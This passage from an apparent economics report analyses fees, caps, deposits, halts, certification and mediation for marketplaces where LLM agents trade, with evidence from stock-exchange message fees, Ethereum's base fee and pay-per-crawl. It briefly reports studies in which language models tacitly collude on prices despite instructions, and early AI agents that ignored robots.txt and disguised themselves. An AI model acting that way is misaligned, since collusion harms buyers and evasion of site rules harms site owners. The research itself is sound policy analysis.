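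Agents can read in full the disclosures that people usually skip. That helps when the information affects the buyer, as with the transparency badge in Huang and Xiao's rental simulation. But a procurement agent told to find the cheapest guards has no reason to act on a statement about injuries to workers. The statement protects workers only if it changes a fee, a ranking or permission to trade.

Companies may also file every required statement while the harm continues. Darapaneni and colleagues call this compliance theatre, and recommend auditing the measured harm instead of the paperwork. For machine guards, an auditor could compare a year of injury reports with what the vendors said when they sold the guards.

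## When would limits, deposits or exclusion work better than a price?

An operator that can identify agents and estimate their harm still has to decide whether to charge for the harm or limit it. A fee lets agents choose their amount of activity, while a cap fixes it in advance. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each does better.

### Fee or cap

In the earlier example of a shared price service, each thousand queries did $3 of harm. If the operator knows what the queries are worth, a fee of $3 per thousand and a cap of six thousand a day have the same effect. The results differ when it has to set the rule before it knows how much agents will want to query that day. On average, the fee then produces a larger total than the cap by

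*s*²(*b* − *d*) / (2*b*²)

Here *b* is the rate at which the value of another unit to the principals falls as volume grows, and *d* is the rate at which the harm from another unit rises. The term *s*² is the variance of what a unit is worth, which measures how far off the operator's forecast tends to be. In the example, each additional thousand queries is worth $1 less than the one before, so *b* is 1. If queries are worth $1 more than expected on half of all days and $1 less on the others, *s*² is also 1.

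The formula compares the benefit of flexibility with the harm it does. When queries are worth *e* more than expected, agents that face a fee make *e*/*b* more of them. If every query does the same harm, this adds *e*²/(2*b*) to the total compared with a cap. If the harm per query rises with traffic, the swings in traffic add *de*²/(2*b*²) of harm. Subtracting this added harm from the gain and averaging over all days gives Weitzman's result.

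| Harm from another thousand queries | Average daily total with a $3 fee | Average daily total with a cap of six thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Always $3 (*d* = 0) | $18.50 | $18.00 |
| Nothing up to five thousand, then rising by $3 per thousand (*d* = 3) | $33.50 | $34.50 |

A fee is therefore the better rule for steady congestion. A cap may work better on a nearly full server, where each extra message does far more harm than the last. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't favour either rule, unless queries tend to be worth most on the days when they do the most harm, which would favour the cap.

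A market crash is an extreme case of rising harm. Suppose each thousand queries does $3 of harm as before, but the service also fails if traffic passes 6,500 queries, which costs other people $100. With a $3 fee, traffic reaches 7,000 on half of all days and the service fails. A $3.50 fee would be just enough to prevent this, but only because demand in the example never exceeds the forecast by more than $1. When every agent is rushing to sell, the operator can't know how high the fee would have to be. The best rule here is a $3 fee with a cap of 6,500 queries, because on quiet days a cap alone would let through queries worth less than the harm they do.

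Agents may make such rushes more likely. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, points out that agents built on the same model may share their errors. If a hundred agents all misjudge demand in the same way, their errors don't cancel out as independent errors mostly would. The total then swings ten times as far, so *s*² and the loss from choosing the wrong rule are both a hundred times as large.

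### Rate limits and tradable allowances

A rate limit is the simplest cap. The operator counts each account's queries and refuses any beyond, say, a hundred a minute, without having to put a dollar value on anything. This slows down people whose work comes in bursts. A shop that checks two thousand prices every night has to wait twenty minutes, even if the server is otherwise idle. The limit also doesn't control the total number of queries, so a thousand accounts can overwhelm a server while each stays within its allowance.

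The operator can instead cap the total number of queries and issue allowances that principals may sell to one another. With a cap of six thousand queries, an allowance for a thousand would trade at about $2 on a low-demand day and $4 on a high-demand day. A principal that needs few queries can sell its spare allowances to one that needs more, so the cap does less damage than an equal limit on everyone.

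Someone has to decide who gets the initial allowances. *AI Cap-and-Trade*, which proposes such a system for AI companies' computing, describes two ways to give them away. Under grandfathering, each company gets a fraction of its past use. At 60 per cent, a principal whose agent made 10,000 queries would get 6,000, while one whose agent stored yesterday's prices and made only 1,000 would get 600. Benchmarking ties the allowance to output, for example ten queries for every completed purchase. This rewards efficient agents, but the number of allowances grows with purchases, so the system no longer guarantees that traffic stays below the point where the server fails.

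Governments often give away emission allowances so that companies don't move to places with laxer rules. A marketplace could do the same to keep its traders. An agent that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so each query still has a price. But the principals as a group pay the operator nothing, which leaves no revenue for the people harmed.

### Automatic halts

A halt stops all trading when the market crosses a preset threshold, such as a 10 per cent fall in price within five minutes. Software rejects new orders and holds the ones already waiting, which gives people time to work out what is happening. Trading resumes after a fixed pause or once a person has found the cause. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents make decisions too fast for people to supervise in real time, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

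It can also catch problems that limits on individual accounts miss. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to failures of the whole system. For example, thousands of agents could react to the same rumour while each stays within its rate limit.

False alarms are the main cost of halts to honest users, who can't trade until the halt ends. Suppose a halt costs them $2,000 and a crash would cost other people $500,000. If halts reliably prevent crashes, they are worth having as long as at least one alarm in 250 would otherwise have led to a crash. This favors a sensitive trigger, though agents that know the threshold may sell early to avoid being unable to sell during a halt, and so trigger the halt themselves.

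Forty orders for unsafe machine guards would not trigger a halt. Prices and volumes in the marketplace would look ordinary, because the injuries happen in a factory.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit suits harm that is rare, serious and slow to appear. The agent's owner pays it before trading and gets it back if nobody proves harm within a set period. If someone does, the money goes to the person harmed. *AI Cap-and-Trade* suggests a similar deposit for AI companies and cites Michigan's bottle deposits, under which people returned 95 per cent of bottles after one year. But bottles are an easy case, because handing one in proves it was returned. Harm can be harder to prove. For example, a worker with an injured hand would have to show which order the guard came from.

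Let *h* be the harm when something goes wrong and *p* the chance that someone detects it and traces it to the right agent. An owner who puts down a deposit *D* expects to lose *pD* for each harmful event. For this to equal the harm, the deposit must be

*D* = *h* / *p*

In the earlier example, a batch of cheap guards had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an injury that would cost a worker $40,000. If investigators trace one such injury in four, the deposit has to be $160,000 for the expected charge per batch to equal the expected harm of $40. With a deposit of only $40,000, the expected charge would be $10, too little to stop a deal that gains the manufacturer and the vendor $30 together.

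The injured worker needs $40,000 of the $160,000. Paying her the whole amount would give other people a strong reason to invent injuries. The remaining $120,000 could go into a fund for workers whose injuries nobody traced to an agent. On average, it would be enough for all three of them. But the fund would need a looser standard of proof than the deposit, or those workers could not claim.

Large deposits also hurt honest traders. If investigators wrongly blame one harmless batch in 10,000, an honest buyer with a $160,000 deposit expects to lose $16 on each batch, more than half of the $30 gain. At 8 per cent interest, tying up the deposit also costs $12,800 a year, the gain from 427 batches. A small workshop could not afford that, though a big manufacturer could. An insurer might guarantee the deposit for a premium, but it would have to judge how careful each buyer was.

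The deposit also has to cover all the harm an agent can cause before someone notices. If faulty guards injure two workers before the first claim arrives, a $160,000 deposit is only half of what the operator needs. Limiting the number of open orders as well would keep the deposit manageable.

### Admitting only tested agents

An operator can also exclude agents that haven't passed a test. A tester runs each agent through trial deals, and the operator admits it only if it behaves acceptably. Even honest developers have to pay for the test and wait for the result, and the test wrongly rejects some good agents.

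Suppose 1,000 agents apply, 20 of them would each do $5,000 of harm, and the test catches 16 of those. If testing costs $40 an agent and wrongly rejects 49 good ones that would each have produced $500 of benefit, the total cost is $64,500, which is less than the $80,000 of harm prevented. If only five applicants were harmful and the test caught four, it would prevent just $20,000 of harm at about the same cost. Certification is therefore easier to justify where harmful agents are common or can do great damage. Tomašev and colleagues similarly expect that agents in riskier sectors will have to pass tests in a closed market first.

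Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) accept in *The Market Is the Reward* that certification can prevent many failures. They cite evidence that language models tacitly collude in pricing games even when told not to, which is a good reason to test them before they set prices. But they also argue that an agent's behaviour depends on the market's rules and on the other agents in it. An agent that competes fiercely against other agents may collude with a copy of itself. The operator would therefore have to repeat the test whenever the rules, the mix of agents or the model changed.

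A certified agent can still cause harm if it follows an instruction to buy the cheapest machine guards, so in that case the operator would do better to require a certificate for the guards.

### Keeping the agent market separate

Tomašev and colleagues use the term permeability for how much events inside an agent market affect the economy outside it, and vice versa. Permeability is highest when agents trade in ordinary markets with ordinary money, which the researchers expect to happen by default. A market with no permeability would be safe but useless, because its agents couldn't do anything outside it, such as buy train tickets for their principals.

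A special currency for agents could provide partial separation. Principals would buy it with ordinary money, and an operator or regulator would control how much they could convert back. If conversions were limited to $10,000 a day, a collapse among the agents could pull no more than that out of the market in a day. The limit would also hurt honest users, because in a crisis they couldn't get their money out either.

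In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter barriers. Agents would reach outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check payments, messages and code before they took effect. If each check took two minutes, checking a thousand orders would take more than 33 hours. Reviewers under that much pressure might approve nearly everything, so the checks would work better if reserved for large or unusual orders.

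These barriers mainly contain financial trouble. A currency limit doesn't protect the factory workers, because the guards are physical goods that are delivered outside the market. A person who checked each order could help them, but only if the check covered the safety of the goods. A single operator also can't achieve much separation, because a principal who dislikes one market's barriers can send an agent to another. Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability as the result of many people's choices.

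### Changing which agents people choose

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, look at the earlier choice of which agent to send. They propose a mediator that restricts this choice, pays people to choose differently, recommends an agent or supplies information, but doesn't trade on anyone's behalf.

In their small example, two parties bargain over a contract through agents. Each can choose an expensive or a cheap model, and Player 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell of this table shows Player 1's payoff and then Player 2's. The table omits Player 2's expensive model, which always gives Player 2 a lower payoff than the cheap model with the tool.

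| | Player 2 uses the cheap model without the tool | Player 2 uses the cheap model with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses the expensive model | 3.41, 4.81 | 2.51, 5.04 |
| Player 1 uses the cheap model | 4.62, 3.85 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 always does better with the cheap model and Player 2 always does better with the tool, so they end up with 3.90 each, or 7.80 together. If the platform forbids the tool, the total rises to 8.47. The tool raises Player 2's payoff by only 0.05 and lowers Player 1's by 0.72, partly because it shifts bargaining power.

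The ban leaves Player 2 slightly worse off. It has no advantage over a fee here, since any charge above 0.05 would persuade Player 2 to give up the tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a ban as a fee so high that nobody pays it. A ban is simpler when the operator knows that a tool is harmful in nearly every use but doesn't know how much harm it does.

Promising a payment can sometimes change behavior even if no one ever collects it. Suppose two agents must use the same message format to understand each other, but their owners prefer different formats. A mediator promises a bonus to an owner who picks format L while the other picks format S. If the bonus is large enough, both owners pick L whatever they expect the other to do, so the mediator pays nothing. An operator could introduce a format with a field for expected harm this way.

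Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply their idea to recorded results from bargaining between 13 language models. They calculate that limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models, apart from one outdated version, would raise the combined payoff by about 11 per cent. If that version stayed on the list, the two sides could settle on an outcome worse than having no restriction, so a ban can easily backfire if the operator picks the wrong list. The results favour recommendations over bans, since recommending pairs of models and giving vouchers to those who complied would raise the payoff by about 30 per cent, at a cost of about 10 per cent of the original payoff.

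These payoffs all go to the two parties. If the price tool also warned buyers about unsafe goods and so spared workers a harm worth 1, banning it would lower the overall total by 0.33. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can affect outsiders, though their examples are companies that supply tools, data and models. They suggest treating outsiders as additional players. The mediator would then need a figure for the harm to each outsider, as an auction with a harm term does.

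### What protocols and live marketplaces provide

Aldridge lists the main open standards for trade between agents and the question that each answers.

| Standard | What it provides | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | A common way for agents to find and use outside tools and data | Can the agent reach the resource? |
| x402 | Payment in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, when a server asks for it | Can the agent pay? |
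| ERC-8004, a draft standard | Public registries of agents' identities, client feedback and independent checks | Is the agent who it claims to be, and has it behaved well? |
| None yet | – | Who gets the resource when many agents want it? |

Aldridge calls the unanswered question the missing layer of agent commerce and proposes her own matching method to answer it. She also works with a company that develops a trading system the survey describes. Her list includes no question about people outside the deal, and her matching method accounts only for the agents that want the resource.

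The standards could support some of the rules above. For example, an ERC-8004 validator could record that an agent had passed a safety test. But the reputation registry takes feedback from clients, which excludes outsiders such as a neighbour kept awake by a delivery truck. The x402 standard lets an agent pay without opening an account. This is convenient for honest buyers, but an operator that wanted to impose a rate limit or a deposit would have to require an identity from another system.

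Experiments with live marketplaces have also focused on the traders. In *Project Deal*, the classified-ads market described earlier, 69 employees' agents made deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic measured prices, the number of deals and participants' satisfaction. It also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did, yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. These findings don't cover effects on people outside the market. The goods included ping-pong balls and used snowboards, so the trades probably did little harm to outsiders.

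In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (Hitzig et al., 2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices sent agents to trade books they wanted to give away. Chen and colleagues report that 201 people took part. On a scale based on their own rankings of the books, participants scored 0.55 on average when 0.89 was possible. Imprecise knowledge of what people wanted to read accounted for 85 per cent of the shortfall.

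Chen and colleagues describe a study that pairs tests of agents with market rules for registration, rate limits and failed deals, which protect traders from impostors, congestion and broken promises. Each book could go to only one person, so a swap could also hurt the chances of a participant who wasn't part of it. Scoring every participant captures that effect, but not effects on people who never joined.

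### Why would an operator adopt these rules?

An operator will probably introduce rate limits without being told to, because they protect its own paying traders. It has less reason to adopt rules that protect outsiders. If the marketplace takes a 2 per cent commission, blocking an $85 order for machine guards would save the workers $40 in expected harm but cost the operator $1.70 in revenue. The operator might still block the order to avoid bad publicity, but only if someone connected an injury with the marketplace.

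Competition makes this worse. Suppose two marketplaces each earn $1,000 a day. If both require deposits, some traders leave and each marketplace earns $900. If only one does, it earns $500 and its rival earns $1,500. Each therefore earns more without deposits, whatever the other does. They also wouldn't gain by agreeing to both require deposits, because their combined earnings would fall from $2,000 to $1,800. The rule benefits the workers, who don't pay the marketplaces commission.

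Anthropic writes in its report on *Project Deal* that legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf don't exist yet, but general laws on online marketplaces apply whether a person or an agent makes the trade. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets anyone report an illegal listing to the company that hosts it, even someone who has never used the site. A company that ignores a clear and well-founded report can lose its protection from liability for that listing. But it has no general duty to search for illegal listings, and lawful purchases can also harm people. The Act also requires many consumer marketplaces to collect traders' names and contact details, but not marketplaces where businesses sell only to each other, as in the machine guard example.

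In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act makes online marketplaces verify the identity of high-volume sellers. It doesn't make them pay for injuries, and courts have disagreed about whether other laws do. In 2020, a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for a defective laptop battery that another company had sold through its site. A year later, the Texas Supreme Court considered the case of a toddler who had swallowed a battery from a remote control that another company had sold through Amazon. It held that Amazon was not the seller under the state's product liability law because it had never owned the remote control.

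## What have charges and limits done where automated traders already operate?

Some regulators and operators already charge for the traffic that software creates. In April 2012, Canada and Italy began charging stock traders for sending many orders. The Ethereum blockchain introduced an automatic congestion fee in 2021, and since 2025 some websites have asked automated visitors to pay for each page. These cases show how automated traders respond to charges and who ends up worse off, although most of the software isn't run by language models.

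### Canada's fee per message

Most orders on a stock exchange never lead to a trade. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share and earns the gap between its two prices, called the bid-ask spread. It has to send the exchange another message to change its offers each time news arrives, or a faster trader will accept the outdated price.

Canada's market regulator monitors these messages for abuse. It used to recover its costs by charging only for completed trades. From 1 April 2012, it also charged for every order, change and cancellation to cover its computing costs. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared March with April 2012 for 248 Toronto-listed stocks. They adjusted for a US measure of market volatility but had no comparison market.

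Messages fell by about 30 per cent after the fee took effect. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) reports a fall of about 20 per cent for high-frequency traders, the firms that trade fastest. The fee may not explain the whole fall, because the value of shares traded also fell by 24 per cent between the two months. But the heaviest senders' share of all messages dropped from 84 to 80 per cent, which suggests that the fee contributed.

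The fee was tiny, about 0.022 cents a message in April, so a typical heavy sender with 250,000 messages a day would have paid about $55 a day. Malinova and colleagues think firms cut back because they couldn't predict the amount. The regulator divided its costs according to each trader's share of all messages, so what one firm owed depended on how many messages the others sent.

Bid-ask spreads widened by 9 per cent. Market makers who update their offers less often are more likely to trade at an outdated price, and they quote wider spreads to cover that risk. Large institutions paid the wider spreads, but their profits on immediately executed orders rose, and their overall results didn't change significantly.

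Ordinary investors paid about the same spread as before, but they lost more on limit orders, which wait at a fixed price until somebody accepts and make up nearly half their trading. Measured against the day's closing price, ordinary investors' average loss rose from about $3.90 to $6.40 per $10,000 traded. They therefore bore some of the cost of the regulator's fees, even though electronic traders paid over 95 per cent of those fees, up from about 80 per cent. Malinova and colleagues add that institutions often manage ordinary people's savings, which may return some of the loss.

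### Italy's limit on orders per trade

The Milan stock exchange introduced a different charge on 2 April 2012, at the Italian regulator's request. Each day, the exchange counted how many orders each member firm sent per trade. A firm paid 1 cent for each order above 100 per trade, rising to 2 cents above 500 and 2.5 cents above 1,000. No firm paid more than €1,000 a day.

That cap weakened the heaviest users' incentive to send fewer orders. A firm that made 1,000 trades could send 100,000 orders free, then pay €1,000 for the next 100,000 and nothing for any beyond that. Before the change, the most extreme firm averaged 1,947 orders per trade. It would have paid the same €1,000 at 200.

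The average order-to-trade ratio on the exchange nevertheless fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less, and the charge raised almost no money. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, suspect that firms feared provoking the regulator into tougher measures. About three of the roughly 90 member firms would have paid most of the charges, so the regulator could easily have told them what it wanted.

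Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar stocks from five other European countries, for two months before and after the change. The bid-ask spread didn't widen relative to the comparison stocks. But the value of shares on offer fell by about 20 per cent at the best prices and by about 30 per cent across the best five price levels. Trades also moved prices about 45 per cent further. Friederich and Payne didn't measure ordinary investors' results separately, but the unchanged spread suggests that small orders cost about the same, while pension funds and others who trade in large blocks probably paid more.

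By contrast, Capelle-Blancard (2015), in *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?*, found no lasting effect on trading, spreads or volatility when he compared about 100 Italian stocks with 120 German ones over three years. Trading did fall in the four months around the change, so the effect may have been temporary. Friederich and Payne, however, got the same results when they extended their study to four months after the change. Capelle-Blancard also had no data on how many shares were on offer at each price, which is where Friederich and Payne found the clearest effect. His longer period includes the eurozone debt crisis, which hit Italy much harder than Germany. The evidence for short-term damage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lasted.

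Similar charges had different effects on other exchanges. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that traders on the Oslo exchange sent fewer orders per trade after it introduced a fee, while spreads and the quantity on offer changed little. They credit the fee's design, which encouraged firms to keep offering shares. In the United States, Direct Edge dropped its charge after three months. According to Friederich and Payne, the exchange told its regulator that the charge may have discouraged useful offers, particularly in shares that trade rarely and need frequent price updates.

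### Taxes on high-frequency orders and on share purchases

In 2013 Italy added a 0.02 per cent tax on the value of certain high-frequency orders. Markets Media's *Volumes predicted to plummet as FTT takes hold in Europe* reports that it applied to orders that a trader changed or cancelled within half a second, if these made up more than 60 per cent of the relevant total for that share. The tax on a €10,000 order was €2, or 200 times the 1-cent charge for exceeding the Milan exchange's order limit. Market makers were exempt, and the exemption was probably necessary. In Toronto, the heaviest senders completed only about 3 per cent of the volume they offered in limit orders, so nearly all of them would have exceeded a 60 per cent limit.

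Italy introduced this tax together with a general tax on share purchases, and Capelle-Blancard's analysis estimates their combined effect by comparing the taxed stocks with German stocks and smaller untaxed Italian ones. Trading on the exchange fell slightly, then recovered when the government extended the tax to derivatives. He found no net change in spreads. Private trades outside the exchange, which were taxed at a higher rate, fell substantially. His figures don't cover message traffic or ordinary investors' returns.

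Traders owed the share tax only on the shares they had added by the end of the day. A saver who bought €10,000 of shares on the exchange in 2013 and kept them owed €12. A trader whose program bought and sold the same shares a thousand times and ended the day with none owed nothing under this part of the law.

In August 2012, France introduced a tax on purchases of shares in large French companies only. *The impact of the French securities transaction tax on market liquidity and volatility* compares these companies with smaller French companies and with foreign companies on the same exchange. Trading fell, but the study found no significant effect on how far trades moved prices. It doesn't track messages, which the purchase tax didn't cover. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2013) found no lasting change in spreads or volatility, and thought the exemption for market makers was the likely reason.

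Studies disagree about how long the fall in trading lasted. Earlier research found a lasting drop of at least 10 per cent, according to *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022). That paper separates out the purchases investors had hurried to make before the tax began, and finds only weak evidence of a long-run fall.

### Removing the advantage of speed

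An exchange can also limit the advantage of speed without charging anyone. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a few seconds and fills them together at one price, so a trader gains nothing by arriving a microsecond earlier. Taiwan's stock exchange worked this way until 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Aldridge reports that after the switch, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Batch auctions had apparently given those investors some protection while making the market work less well overall.

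### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum is a shared ledger on which people and programs trade digital tokens. It records transactions in blocks, one roughly every 12 seconds, and each block has room for a limited amount of computing work, measured in units called gas. Until August 2021, users paid whatever they bid for space in a block, so they had to guess how much was enough. A change called EIP-1559 replaced most of this guesswork with a base fee per unit of gas, which is the same for everyone in a block.

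The software adjusts the fee after every block. If the current fee is *b*, the block used *g* units of gas and the target is *T*, the next fee is

*b* × [1 + (*g* − *T*) / (8*T*)]

At launch the target was 15 million units and the maximum 30 million. A full block raises the fee by 12.5 per cent, an empty one lowers it by the same percentage, and a half-full one leaves it unchanged. Ten full blocks in a row, which take about two minutes, more than triple it. Users can add a tip for whoever assembles the block, but the software destroys the base fee. This stops the assembler from profiting by filling blocks with fake transactions to push the fee up, but it also leaves no revenue to compensate anyone.

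In *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that users waited less after the change and that people in the same block paid more similar prices. The change had only a small effect on the overall level of fees, which isn't surprising because pricing space better doesn't create much more of it. In *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) studied the first month and found that blocks used about the target amount of gas on average but swung sharply between nearly full and nearly empty. They also found that the fee rose too slowly when demand surged.

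The base fee charges a trading bot for the space it takes from others, but not for the harm its trades cause. Suppose a person orders $10,000 of tokens and accepts a price up to 1 per cent worse than the current one. A bot sees the waiting order, buys first to push the price up, and sells after the person has bought at the higher price. The person loses up to $100. The bot pays the base fee on its two transactions, the same as it would pay for two trades that hurt nobody.

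The bot may also pay the people who assemble the block to place its transactions just before and after its victim's, which gives them a share of the profit. Aldridge describes this as an institutionalised form of front-running, or trading ahead of someone else's known order. A higher base fee would make small thefts unprofitable, but it would also price out small honest trades.

### Charges for automated visitors to websites

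Websites have traditionally used a text file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but compliance is voluntary. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how some early AI agents ignored these files and disguised themselves, and how sites reported much heavier traffic and responded by blocking automated visitors of all kinds.

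Bots can be expensive for the websites they visit. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), the foundation behind Wikipedia reported that bots made about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which are stored on nearby servers, while bots also read obscure pages that have to come from the main data centres, which costs more. On these figures, the average bot page view produced more than three times as much expensive traffic as the average human one.

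Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, launched a payment system called pay-per-crawl in July 2025. *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) explains that a site owner can admit each AI crawler free, block it, or charge it a flat price per request. When a crawler requests a paid page, Cloudflare sends back the price with a standard code meaning "payment required". The crawler can agree to the price and request the page again, or leave. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner.

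The site owner sets the price and keeps the revenue, so the charge covers the owner's losses as the owner sees them. These may include server costs and lost advertising income, which is the harm behind the toll in Hasan's model. At launch, the price was the same for every page on a site. The system doesn't limit the price to the harm, so a site with information that nobody else has can charge whatever an AI company will pay.

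Figures on uptake mostly describe the sellers. Cloudflare said in July 2025 that more than a million customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. That September, in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase* (2025), it said sites on its network were sending over a billion "payment required" codes a day. A crawler that leaves without paying still adds to that total, so it doesn't measure how much money site owners received.

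The system also depends on crawlers identifying themselves, but an agent that works through its user's own browser can look just like the user. Pattison and colleagues argue that such an agent should usually have the same access as the person who sent it, and that a site should restrict it only to prevent a concrete harm, using the least restrictive means. A charge that covered the extra server load would fit that principle fairly well, but one that made comparison shopping too expensive would not, though a shop with higher prices than its rivals might benefit from it.

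These charges apply without evidence of harm, but courts have sometimes required it. In 2000, a US court ordered an auction-comparison company to stop running a crawler that generated about 1.5 per cent of eBay's daily traffic. Three years later, California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails hadn't damaged or impaired its computers.

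### Harm, or whatever was easy to count

| Charge | What it counts | What sets the level | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's message fee | Orders, changes, cancellations and trades | The regulator's computing costs | The regulator |
| Milan's order limit | Orders per trade, for each firm | Fixed thresholds and rates | The exchange |
| Italian and French share taxes | Net purchases | A percentage fixed by law | The state |
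| Ethereum's base fee | Computing work | Recent demand against a target | Nobody |
| Pay-per-crawl | Page requests | The site owner's choice | The site owner |

None of these charges was based on a measurement of the harm that one more action does to other people. Canada's came closest to using an actual cost, but it divided a total bill among messages. If everybody had sent half as many messages, the fee per message would have roughly doubled, even though each message would have done no more harm. Milan's regulator was worried about manipulation and overloaded systems, yet the exchange charged the same one-cent fee for deceptive and honest orders.

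Ethereum's fee tracks one kind of harm much better than the others do. When blocks are full, a transaction takes space that someone else wanted, and the fee rises to about what that person would have paid, so nobody has to estimate the loss. But the target block size was a technical choice, based on how much data the network's computers could handle.

### What carries over to LLM agents

A seller's agent that keeps its prices and stock up to date is in much the same position as a market maker. A fee on every message would encourage it to update less often, and buyers would waste time on offers that no longer exist. The Canadian and Italian results are a good reason to leave such updates out of the message count. Oslo's experience suggests that this kind of design can work, though the operator has to stop agents from disguising other messages as updates.

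Ethereum also shows that an operator can collect a fee without knowing who is paying. An owner pays the same total for a thousand transactions whether they come from one account or a thousand. A marketplace that charged this way could admit strangers as long as they paid first.

A base fee would therefore suit a shared price service, where the operator can see how busy its servers are. It would not protect the factory workers, because an order for unsafe machine guards creates almost no traffic.

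The size of the response in Canada and Italy is less likely to carry over to LLM agents. The traders there were specialised firms that read regulators' notices and rewrote their programs within weeks. An LLM agent might ignore a small fee if its instructions don't mention costs, and its owner might not notice a few extra cents on the bill. An operator also couldn't rely on private warnings to three firms if the traffic came from a million households.

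Milan also handled over 80 per cent of electronic trading in Italian shares, and that proportion fell by only about three percentage points after the charge began, although rival venues had none. Friederich and Payne suggest that those rivals may have relied on Milan's prices, or on the same few market makers. An agent that can buy the same shoes through a dozen marketplaces has far less reason to stay with one that charges it.

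## Do people outside the deals gain or lose when others use agents?

People who shop without an agent could lose or gain when other customers start using one. They could lose because sellers change their prices in response. Ordinary investors lost indirectly in a similar way when Canada's regulator began charging for messages. Electronic traders paid nearly all the fees, but ordinary investors bore some of the cost. People without agents could also gain if other people's agents push prices down or find out which sellers are worth using. Economic theory predicts both effects, and researchers have begun to test the predictions on simulated shoppers and on people.

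### Who pays when assistants cancel a fee

In the earlier car-rental example, assistants cancelled an add-on that had covered $10 of the $80 cost of a day's rental. Let *m* be what the add-on earns from each customer who pays for it, and *a* the share of customers whose assistants cancel it. If competition already keeps the company's profit at zero, it has to raise the advertised rate by *ma*. When half the customers have assistants, the rise is

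*m* × *a* = $10 × 0.5 = $5

In this calculation, the adopters' total gain always equals everyone else's total loss, but the amounts per person change as more people adopt. At 90 per cent adoption, the rate rises by $9, so each adopter gains only $1 and each remaining customer loses $9. Once everyone has an assistant, everyone pays $80 again, plus whatever the assistant costs, but nobody wants to give theirs up because that would add $10 to their bill.

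*Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2012) studies similar charges in banking, where customers who run up overdraft fees can subsidise those who avoid them. Huang and Xiao use the $5 figure as a benchmark for their simulated rental market. They point out that this benchmark is fragile, because a rival that charged one price with no extra fees could win customers from a company that relied on the add-on.

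### When careful shoppers protect everyone else

*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) uses "ripoff externality" for markets in which some customers get better deals because others pay avoidable charges. In a "search externality", well-informed customers instead improve the deals everyone gets.

Suppose two sellers offer a product that is worth $100 to every customer and costs nothing to make. Customers who don't compare prices pick a seller at random. If nobody compares, both sellers charge $100. If half the customers have agents that compare, sellers have a reason to cut their prices. In the model Armstrong uses, customers with agents then pay about $45 on average and the others about $55, so both groups of customers are better off than before.

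But more sellers don't help everyone. With four sellers, customers who compare prices pay about $35 and the others pay about $65. Each seller is now less likely to be the cheapest, so it relies more on charging high prices to people who don't compare.

A price cap meant to protect those people can raise the average price. Suppose it costs $5 to compare the two sellers' prices. About 95 per cent of customers compare, and customers spend an average of about $10, including the cost of comparing. A few still pay far more, so the operator caps the price at $25. Comparing now saves customers less than the $5 it costs, so they stop doing it, and both sellers charge $25.

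Armstrong's search externality also depends on sellers offering everyone the same terms. If sellers can offer informed and uninformed customers separate contracts, the informed ones no longer protect the others. Requiring agents to identify themselves helps an operator charge for harm, but it could also help sellers work out which customers are shopping without an agent and offer them different terms.

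Agents can leave some customers of the same platform better off and others worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) compares a platform with two sellers with and without an AI shopping agent. The agent may lower both sellers' prices, which hurts no customer, or it may raise one seller's price and lower the other's. In the second case, some customers who stay with the more expensive seller are worse off.

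### Learning from other people's searches

Agents also produce information that later buyers can use. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace in which buyers check sellers before choosing one, and later buyers see the results. For example, an agent might ask whether a caterer is free on a certain date and can meet a guest's dietary needs.

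Suppose a suitable caterer would leave a buyer at most $60 better off, and each check takes $15 worth of time. A buyer will check a caterer only if she thinks the chance of a match is above 25 per cent. If the first few buyers happen to have unusual needs, that estimate may fall to 20 per cent. Nobody then checks the caterer again, so nobody finds out that the estimate was too low. If agents cut the cost of a check to $3, the keenest buyers will keep checking while they think the chance is above 5 per cent.

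Lucier and colleagues prove that, with fixed prices, cheaper checks never reduce buyers' long-run gains or the number of sellers who are eventually judged accurately. More thorough checks can reduce either one. For example, if an agent asks caterers five questions instead of one, more of them will fail, and a marketplace record that says only "failed" doesn't distinguish a caterer who was busy that day from one who can't cook.

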